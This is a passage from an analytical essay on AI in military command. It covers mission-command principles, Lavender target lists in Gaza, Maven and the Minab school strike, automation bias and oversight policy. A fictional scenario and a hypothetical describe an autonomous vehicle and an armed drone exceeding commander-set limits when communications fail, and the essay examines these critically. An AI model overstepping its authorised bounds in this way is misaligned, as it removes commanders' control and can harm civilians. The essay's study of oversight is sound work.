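In 2020 Robert Bunker had assessed, for the Association of the United States Army, which principles of mission command a machine could satisfy. Hepworth and colleagues revise his answers upward:

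| Principle | Bunker's rating | Revised rating | Reason for the revised rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine does not trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | The machine can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the intent |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent supplies goals and constraints for the software to optimise within |
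| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders give the end state and the limits without dictating the method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | The machine can respond to an event that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | The machine can estimate risks and compare options |

The evidence for these upgrades is thin. Hepworth and colleagues cite recent progress in AI, but they argue for the new ratings mainly from a fictional mission they wrote, in which the vehicle behaves well. Their "yes" for understanding is also hard to reconcile with their concession elsewhere that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has defined what it would mean for the machine.

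The risk rating also treats estimating a risk and accepting it as one task. Software may be better than a tired captain at estimating how likely a patrol is to spot a vehicle on a certain road. Accepting that risk means deciding that the purpose is worth it and answering for the result, which the commander does in the paper's own scenario.

The case is stronger for intent and orders, at least as a programme of research. Hepworth and colleagues point to JSwarm, a command language for swarms modelled on the Australian Aboriginal language Jingulu, and to Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for describing roles, constraints and goals to both people and machines. They recognise that a real mission would need such an encoding, because software cannot act directly on a paragraph written for officers.

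### The casualty-evacuation story

In the story, a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Headquarters refuses to send a helicopter because of enemy air defences, so the commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle. While a medic loads the casualty, the commander tells the vehicle, in ordinary speech, what matters and where the soldier has to go.

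The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy would probably see the vehicle and might also fire on the rest of the unit. The second runs partly under trees but may have debris across it. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and could drain the vehicle's batteries. The commander compares the estimates, picks the second route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report at once if the risk of detection rises above the normal limit, and to send a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the mission back before it leaves.

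On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, and informs the commander, who agrees. The vehicle has the authority to make this change.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track. Every way round exceeds the limit, and the best adds 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander about the detour and the extra strain on its machinery, but the message doesn't get through. Rather than wait for a reply, the vehicle takes the detour on its own authority, on the grounds that the intent was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander receives the report partway through the detour and approves the change, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

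This closely follows the American doctrine for human subordinates, who should report if they can and act within the intent if they can't. It is also an easy test. On a one-hour journey, adding 7 per cent instead of 5 exceeds the limit by about 72 seconds. After the tree falls, the detour still serves all the aims, since waiting would be bad for both the casualty and concealment. The vehicle is also unarmed, so it can't shoot anyone on the detour.

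Hepworth and colleagues intend their framework to cover all military AI, including weapons, so it is fair to test it on a harder case. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a missile launcher inside a one-kilometre-square box, to protect aircraft that will pass over later. The link fails, and the drone finds that the launcher has driven 70 metres beyond the edge. Following it would serve the purpose of the order. But the commander may have drawn the edge there because of a village or friendly troops, or simply because the launcher had last been seen in the middle of the box. A lieutenant would probably know the reason, or would guess that it was safer to turn back, but the software has only the coordinates.

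When giving orders to a machine, a commander therefore has to specify which limits it may relax when it is out of contact and which it may never cross. The 5 per cent in the story was a preference about time, and relaxing it did little harm. A limit on where a weapon may fire should be absolute unless the commander has expressly said otherwise. Soldiers learn this difference through the rules of engagement and long training, but somebody has to write it down for a machine.

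### Devitt's directives written in advance

Kate Devitt, who brought the phrase "meaningful human command" into this debate in 2023, proposed a more cautious approach. She borrowed from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive to say which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before the mission, setting out the bounded actions a system may take in various scenarios.

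Under Devitt's scheme, the commander might have given the vehicle written permission in advance to take a concealed detour of up to 10 per cent if a tree blocked the road and the link was down. The model of Hepworth and colleagues allows the vehicle to derive that permission from the purpose, which helps if nobody anticipated the obstacle.

Devitt's approach makes accountability easier to trace, because investigators can compare what the machine did with a text that a named person approved. Its weakness is that instructions written in advance may not fit later circumstances, as Patriot's firing criteria showed. Patients recover and change their minds, and wars move to places that nobody considered when writing the directive. A directive would at least need an expiry date and somebody responsible for revising it.

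The choice between acting on the commander's intent and following a list of permissions should depend on the harm the vehicle could do by mistake. Acting on intent seems reasonable for an ambulance, a supply truck or a drone that only takes pictures, and making them stop at every surprise could lead to deaths. For opening fire, a list of permissions is safer, and the vehicle should not attack in situations the list doesn't cover. Some legitimate targets will escape as a result.

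### What replaces judgement and punishment

An officer's statement of intent is short because the reader understands what it leaves out. A lieutenant ordered to keep a road closed until noon understands, without needing to be told, that shelling the refugees on it is forbidden and that a serious abuse may lead to a court martial.

Hepworth and colleagues rely on design and preparation to handle the unstated limits. Engineers would give the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the ethical, legal and doctrinal considerations behind the commander's own decisions, rather than try to predict each action. Designers would work closely with soldiers, the army would certify the system for a type of mission months in advance, and commanders would train with it until they knew its limits. The machine would explain its choices and keep records that people could check afterwards.

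Such training has its own problem, because long experience with a machine can give soldiers confidence in it for the wrong reason. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers take this for affection and start to treat the vehicle like the platoon's dog, but it follows the sergeant because a software quirk makes it give too much weight to familiar data when choosing whom to follow.

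A subordinate needs initiative most in new situations, where tests are least informative. Americans for Responsible Innovation explain that this problem is worse for learned software than for Patriot's written rules, because a system trained on aerial pictures of Houston may perform badly over Germany or Russia. It can also give a wrong answer with high confidence and no warning, and an enemy can study what misleads it. According to a commentary in The Jerusalem Post, a human commander still sets the mission, boundaries, rules of engagement, confidence thresholds and criteria for aborting. Thresholds help when the software is unsure, but a confident mistake will pass even a strict one. Geographical boundaries and criteria for aborting are more robust, because they do not depend on the software recognising what it sees.

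Hepworth and colleagues' answer on punishment is only partly convincing. They reject the idea of an "accountability gap" because people always design, approve and send out the machine, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They would place accountability in the military unit as a whole, with its established rules and team controls. They also suggest giving robots something like a rank to show which missions the army considers them fit for.

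An army can withdraw a machine's certification, much as it relieves an officer. This may do more than a court martial to prevent the next casualty, because one correction can reach every copy of the software. Fear of punishment would not improve a machine, so its absence matters less than whether the people behind the machine have reason to be careful. Holding the unit accountable is a poor way to give them that reason. Nobody faced discipline over the loss of the Tornado in 2003, although several organisations had contributed to it. A scheme of meaningful human command would need to name who approved the limits, who certified the software and who sent the machine out, and specify what each of them answers for.

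### The case for keeping a person in contact

Americans for Responsible Innovation accept that lost communications are the strongest military reason for autonomy, because a jammed drone is useless unless it can continue its mission alone. They argue that lethal autonomy is also most dangerous when communications are lost, because nobody can recall a weapon that has misread the scene. Hepworth and colleagues have no full reply to this, because a commander's intent can guide a machine through a change only if the machine correctly detects it.

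Continuous control has a weakness even while the link works. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) argues that automation bias leaves many of the risks in place even when a person makes the final decision. An operator following twenty drones on one screen may not control any of them, even while in contact with them all.

The two camps also agree more than their slogans suggest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, has proposed limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack. People can set all of these limits before launch and enforce them without a radio link. Of the four elements that Hepworth and colleagues list, only the ability to intervene plainly depends on contact. The camps still disagree about how much a machine may do after contact ends. Some Ukrainian drones have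 onboard guidance that completes the last stretch to a target the pilot has marked. This suggests a good provisional answer for weapons, which is that the machine may complete an attack on a target a person has chosen but may not select a new one.

### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

American policy comes close to that answer for one class of weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including remotely operated platforms. It mainly requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

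The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Under that rule, the armed drone in the example above would not be allowed to attack the launcher. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast attacks.

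The first version, from November 2012, listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. It also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost contact not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A Ukrainian drone that completes an attack on a marked target would meet that requirement. A V2U searching for its own target would count as an autonomous weapon and need the senior review.

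The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023 and left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text is still the latest publicly known version, so it is unclear whether the department has completed the revision.

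Critics want the new version of the directive to cover more. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it has no specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS wants its definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs other weapons, because a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones makes more lethal decisions than any one of those drones. This is a sensible reading, since the definition already depends on who selects the target. It would subject such programs to the same senior review as other autonomous weapons. A narrower provision taken up by Congress, and catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory, would require the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, giving the reason and the expected duration.

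Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a group of experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and private organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Hepworth and colleagues report that by 2025 the group had moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines "judgement", the word used in the American directive, with "control", the word campaigners use. It would let states accept looser supervision of a mine-clearing robot than of an armed drone over a town. It leaves open whether a commander who sets limits before launch and then loses contact has exercised enough judgement or control.

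### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the country's twelfth unified combatant command. The existing eleven each cover a region or a function such as transport (Inside Government Contracts, *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*, 2026). Their commanders take orders from the defence secretary, who takes them from the president. In the spring Hegseth had planned a sub-unified command, which would have answered to one of the existing combatant commanders.

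The new commander would rank near the top of the chain of command but would not command every American drone in battle. The approved mission is to bring the forces and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap unmanned systems (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes "service-like authorities", meaning powers over equipment and personnel like those of the Army or Navy, and a plan to move buying decisions closer to front-line units. A drone company in the Pacific would presumably still take its orders from Indo-Pacific Command. But the new headquarters could greatly influence what that company's drones do when their links fail, because it would help decide which systems the forces buy and how they test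 them.

The command is still only a plan. Vincent reports that its target start date is 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon must send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Until then Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, run the preparations and report directly to Hegseth. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, as Donald Trump did with Space Command in 2019, though the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. A Senate bill would set up a similar robotics command with more limited buying powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that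 Congress may not agree this year.

In April 2026 General Francis Donovan, head of US Southern Command, ordered the creation of a smaller, separate organisation with nearly the same name, the Autonomous Warfare Command (U.S. Southern Command, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It belongs to a regional command that runs operations, so it sits one level below the planned headquarters and closer to the units that send drones out.

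## Target lists in Gaza and Iran: approving what a machine proposes

In Gaza and Iran, software proposed people or buildings to attack, and officers decided whether to approve each target. The officers had the formal right to refuse any proposal, whereas a Ukrainian drone acts on its own when its pilot loses contact. Their actual control over the decision depended on how much time they had for each target and whether they had any information from outside the system.

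### How Lavender built a list

Lavender is a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, to mark suspected militants. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. By the officers' account, the process went roughly like this:

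1. Engineers gave the program data about people whom the army already counted as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The program worked out which features those people shared, then searched surveillance data on the rest of the population for people like them.
3. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, as Fortune (2024) described.
4. The army chose a minimum score, and everyone above it became a potential target.
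5. An officer approved a name, and a second program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when the man had entered his family's home.
6. Aircraft bombed the house, usually at night.

People made the choice in the fourth step. In The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024), one officer said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for who counted as a Hamas operative.

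The army approved general use of the lists after officers checked a sample by hand and found about 90 per cent of the names correct. A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 means 3,700 people wrongly marked. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Lavender and three other Israeli tools used faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that relying on them could lead soldiers to break the rule requiring them to distinguish military targets from civilians.

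One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man. This check would miss a male teacher whom the program had marked by mistake. At that speed, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or seventeen 12-hour shifts.

Two of the officers also said that the army had decided how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. According to a summary of their account in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the limit was 15 or 20 for each junior operative whom Lavender marked. Officers knew that a strike on one battalion commander would kill more than 100 civilians.

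Setting this kind of limit on force is a strategic decision. Senior command made it once, and officers lower down then applied the number to one house after another. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh the expected civilian deaths in each attack against its military advantage, but a fixed limit settles much of that question in advance for a whole class of targets. Over 1,000 strikes, a limit of 15 per strike would allow up to 15,000 civilian deaths without anyone having to approve that total, though the actual toll could be far lower.

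According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, several people discussed each target before the war, and a legal adviser signed off on it. Once the war began, superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. One officer said that he had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to verify each target independently and that it assessed the expected civilian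 harm for each target. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the military's systems, though the evidence suggests that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to on review time, because a directive can require an independent examination that an officer under pressure completes in 20 seconds, and the statement doesn't specify how long analysts took. The conflict over civilian deaths is harder to resolve, because an army can't both assess each strike individually and apply a standing allowance of 15. The six officers' first-hand experience makes their account credible, but their figures are still only testimony.

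### Maven, from detection to strike order

The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, covers much more of the work. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. The data company Palantir is its main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a newly detected target passes through it:

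1. Satellites, drones, radars and other sources feed data into one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition software finds a possible target, such as a vehicle, and draws a yellow box around it.
3. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
4. The system lists the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel.
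5. A user chooses one and orders the strike.
6. The user watches the result on the same screen.

Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Maven now also includes a language model, Anthropic's Claude, that lets users ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

Analysts put most buildings on a target list years before a war, with a location and a description, in what the US military calls deliberate targeting. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while people compile and maintain the list of fixed ones. Maven's image recognition correctly identifies roughly 60 per cent of objects, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), but for a building that an analyst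 classified long ago, the accuracy of the old record matters more.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran war "in just weeks" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). His statement also says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. The seconds presumably refer to single steps and the hours to coordinating a whole set of strikes. Neither figure measures how long a person spent checking a target.

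### One display for the operator and the president

Stanley also told Congress that Maven gives decision-makers, from the forward operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president, a "single pane of glass". Maven has more than 50,000 users, and hundreds can work on the same material at once.

In an older chain of command, a battalion reports to a brigade, which adds what it knows and reports to a division, and so on upward. This is slow and loses detail, but it gives each headquarters a reason to exist and a chance to check whether a report makes sense. A shared display sends the information to everyone without passing it through each headquarters, although formal decision rights stay the same.

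Both senior leaders and operators can bypass the middle of a chain of command. A president can intervene in a single strike, much as the general who chose the bomb did, and an operator can send a target to a four-star general without first persuading a colonel. No published evidence shows a president choosing individual targets on Maven in the Iran war. But intermediate commanders lose some real authority once their superiors no longer depend on them to know what is happening.

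The shared picture has a drawback besides meddling. If the brigade, the division and the general's staff all look at one record, a mistake in it looks the same to all of them, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the first reader's judgment.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported 168 deaths, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) counts at least 123 children among the dead and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

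The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. The IRGC's navy still used buildings on the same block, and Just Security considers those buildings a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016, a wall went up that separated the school from the base. By 2018, satellite pictures showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

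An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but the note stayed in a tool that was not connected to the military's target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, but the automated replacement is years late. In early 2026 the database therefore still listed the school as an IRGC facility.

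The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that this order had left less time to finalise targets. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing target lists and matching them to the operation's aims, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

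People still reviewed the target. The process, which soldiers call the kill chain, included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), confidence that the site was military stayed high from one stage to the next. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the IRGC's navy has no legal reason to object to attacking it.

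After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to map where civilians lived and worked near a target. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was customary but not compulsory, and officials don't know whether it would have raised doubts.

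### What is known about AI's part

By these accounts, the central error was in a record that people had made years before the war. The site then passed through Maven, which did not flag the mistake. No published evidence shows that a program chose to attack a school.

It is unclear how far Maven's ranking moved the site up the list, or whether the site would have been a first-day target without the software. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

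Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, the Los Angeles Times reported, though nobody has explained why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case nobody was checking for such problems. The same gap existed with Patriot in 2003, when no one had the job of comparing the software's assumptions with the actual air traffic.

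The inquiries have moved slowly. In March The Washington Post (2026) reported that the Pentagon's initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. It concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. The mission also said the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior commander at the site, which the officials' account of a mislabelled building did not mention. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that AI's role remained unresolved.

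Palantir and Central Command made changes without waiting for the report. Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data on where civilians are, and automated checks on what a building is used for. Some officials still think another strike like the one in Minab is quite likely.

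### Eighty-six seconds

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one strike every 86.4 seconds. The time available for each targeting decision depends on how many reviewers there are and when they start, since they can work in parallel and begin before the war. An essay in War on the Rocks mistakenly treats the interval between strikes as the decision time.

If all the reviewing must happen within those 24 hours and each reviewer works one 12-hour shift, the number of reviewers needed is 1,000 times the hours of review per target, divided by 12.

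| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 167 |
| 8 hours | 8,000 hours | 667 |

If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer, a civilian-harm adviser and a commander each need half an hour per target, the number of people needed rises from 42 to 209. If the staff have three days instead of one, they need a third as many people.

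An armed force with more than a million people can therefore review 1,000 targets carefully, though it takes a lot of work. Careful review becomes impossible only when one commander has to approve every target alone. In 12 hours, that commander would have 43 seconds per target and could do little more than trust the people and programs at lower levels.

The pace also varied. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) quotes a sworn declaration by Stanley that American forces used 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That averages one every 173 seconds, half the rate of the first day. Prepared targets could still have been struck later, so the first-day rate was largely a choice. Planners had a military reason for it, since they wanted to use surprise to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That reason is strong for a missile launcher,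 which can move, but another hour of checking would usually matter less for a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

### Formal and real authority in numbers

Aghion and Tirole, the economists who separated formal from real authority, gave the idea a simple mathematical form. A superior with the right to decide and a subordinate who makes proposals each try to find out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior accepts the proposal. The subordinate's choice therefore stands when the superior has learned nothing and the subordinate has learned something, which happens with probability

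(1 − *E*) × *e*

If a reviewer learns enough to judge one target in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the program always has a proposal ready (*e* = 1), the result is (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. The reviewer signs every approval, but in nine cases out of ten accepts the program's choice because they have no other information. These values are illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of *E* for Gaza or Iran.

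The model assumes that each party learns either everything or nothing, and that one party's success in finding information doesn't depend on the other's. It also assumes that some projects are so bad that nobody would choose blindly, and that the two parties' interests overlap enough for an uninformed superior to prefer the proposal to doing nothing. A program has no interests, so here the overlap has to mean how often its proposals match what the commander would want.

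The model assumes that an informed subordinate knows which projects are good, and Minab violates that assumption. Suppose instead that a share *q* of the proposals is wrong and that an informed reviewer catches every wrong one. Wrong targets that get through then make up (1 − *E*) × *q* of all proposals. At Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent, a reviewer with *E* = 0.1 lets through 90 wrong targets in every 1,000 proposals. With *E* = 0.9, the number falls to 10.

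The model also helps explain why *E* might be low even among conscientious people. Let *B* be the value of a good choice, and let *α* be the chance that the subordinate's pick is also good for the superior. The superior gains (1 − *eα*) × *B* by being informed. With *e* = 1 and *α* = 0.9, this is a tenth of *B*, so checking hardly seems worthwhile, and it seems less so as the adviser improves. But this formula values a wrong choice at zero, when in a war it may mean bombing a family. Including that harm makes checking much more valuable, provided that the army makes its reviewers take it into account. Aghion and Tirole also found that overload and urgency shift real authority toward the subordinate, and there was plenty of both on the first day in Iran.

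Adding reviewers helps only if they can make different mistakes. If five people each have an independent one-in-two chance of spotting an error, all five will miss it in one case out of 32 on average. If all five read only the same database entry, they may all miss it every time. The reviewers at Minab seem to have been much closer to the second case.

### Experiments on automation bias

In the economists' model, a superior who approves without checking is behaving sensibly, given the effort it would take to find out more. Automation bias goes beyond not checking, because people may follow the machine even when they have contrary evidence in front of them.

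Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested this in 2007 with a simulated command task in which eighteen participants matched weapons to enemy targets. Some versions of the software only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. Reliable software made people faster. But when usually reliable software gave bad advice, accuracy fell further for people given recommendations than for those given organised information. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee correct recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. Maven's ranked list of weapons and a list of first-day targets are both recommendations in this sense.

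Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. One short course on AI could therefore leave officers with the level of knowledge at which people over-rely on it most.

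Neither experiment used working targeting officers, and most participants had no professional experience of such decisions. But experience may not help much. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put professional airline pilots in a simulator with automated aids that sometimes failed, and years of flying did not protect them from errors when the aids failed. Some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes, which is a reason not to leave responsibility vague, as it still is for Minab. Researchers have largely not measured the size of these effects in a real targeting cell, where the reviewer is tired and under orders to hurry.

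### More targets or more checking

The case for AI in targeting begins with how poor the old system was. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his staff left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. American forces also made terrible mistakes, for example in Kabul, before Maven became central to their operations. Lawfare argues that the problem at Minab is the Defense Department's own practices, whether or not AI played a part in the strike.

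The argument is good for Minab in particular. Albergotti points out that comparing old and new satellite pictures, or searching the internet, could have revealed the school. Software can do both overnight for every building on a list. The tragedy is partly a case of too little automation in the routine work of updating records.

CSIS claims more broadly that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its best evidence is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This is strong evidence that Maven reduces the labour needed, but CSIS gives no rate of wrong targets for either cell, so the claim about judgement remains unproven.

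Critics doubt that final human approval is much of a safeguard. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, but AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. Keating's main example is a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship.

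The critics have the stronger argument. Cooper's statement is about formal authority, which nobody disputes, and the failure in Minab happened while that authority was in place.

Both camps could accept much of the same remedy, which is to use the time that software saves to check each target rather than to hit more of them. The 18th Airborne's cell freed almost 2,000 people. If about 200 of them verified targets full-time in 12-hour shifts, they would provide 2,400 person-hours a day, or 2.4 hours for each of 1,000 targets. In the Iran war, the Pentagon instead hit more targets and cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians.

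The essay in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team", a program that keeps testing each recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, and calls for systems that investigators can audit after a mistake. It notes that in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it is wise. A lawful strike on a commander may still wreck secret ceasefire talks. Software can remind staff of the talks, but weighing them against the target is a strategic decision, and an officer with 86 seconds is unlikely to refer it up the chain of command.

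Palantir's new checks on Maven are a step toward such a red team. They will help most if they use sources that the target database doesn't, such as public maps, school registers or recent pictures, because a check based on the same old entry as the recommendation will usually produce the same result. The system should also show the date of the last verification beside every target, and it should not pass on a building that nobody has looked at for a year.

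An army could measure *E* before a war. Instructors could put known errors into a practice list, such as a clinic marked as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch with 20 seconds, five minutes and half an hour per target. Commanders would then know roughly how many wrong targets to expect at a given pace. A political leader who asks for a thousand strikes on the first day could get that estimate with the plan, in time to ask for fewer.

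## AI as a planning staff: experiments with courses of action

Besides choosing targets, planning an operation involves working out which forces go where, in what order and with what fuel, and what they will do if the enemy reacts unexpectedly. Armed forces give this work to a staff, the officers who turn a commander's aim into orders. In US Air Force experiments, software has done part of this work in under a minute, and in one experiment the best program produced workable plans about twice as often as people did.

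### From the aim to the orders

The US Army calls its staff planning process the military decision-making process. The staff analyses the mission and develops several possible plans, called courses of action. It tests each one against a likely enemy response in a wargame, compares the results and recommends a plan. The commander decides, and the staff writes the orders. Other Western armies follow much the same sequence.

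On paper the aim comes from above and the staff works only on the means. But at every step the staff makes small choices that can change the aim under the name of planning. Suppose a division receives the task of securing a port:

| Step | What the staff does | How a choice of aim can slip in |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Restates the task and lists limits and assumptions | "Secure the port" becomes "destroy the force in the port" |
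| Courses of action | Drafts plans and drops those it considers unworkable or unacceptable | The staff drops a slow plan before the commander has seen it |
| Wargaming | Plays each plan against an enemy response | The players stop when the port falls and never ask whether a neighbouring state would join the war |
| Comparison | Scores the plans on criteria such as speed and losses | By weighting the criteria, the staff settles how many casualties a day is worth |
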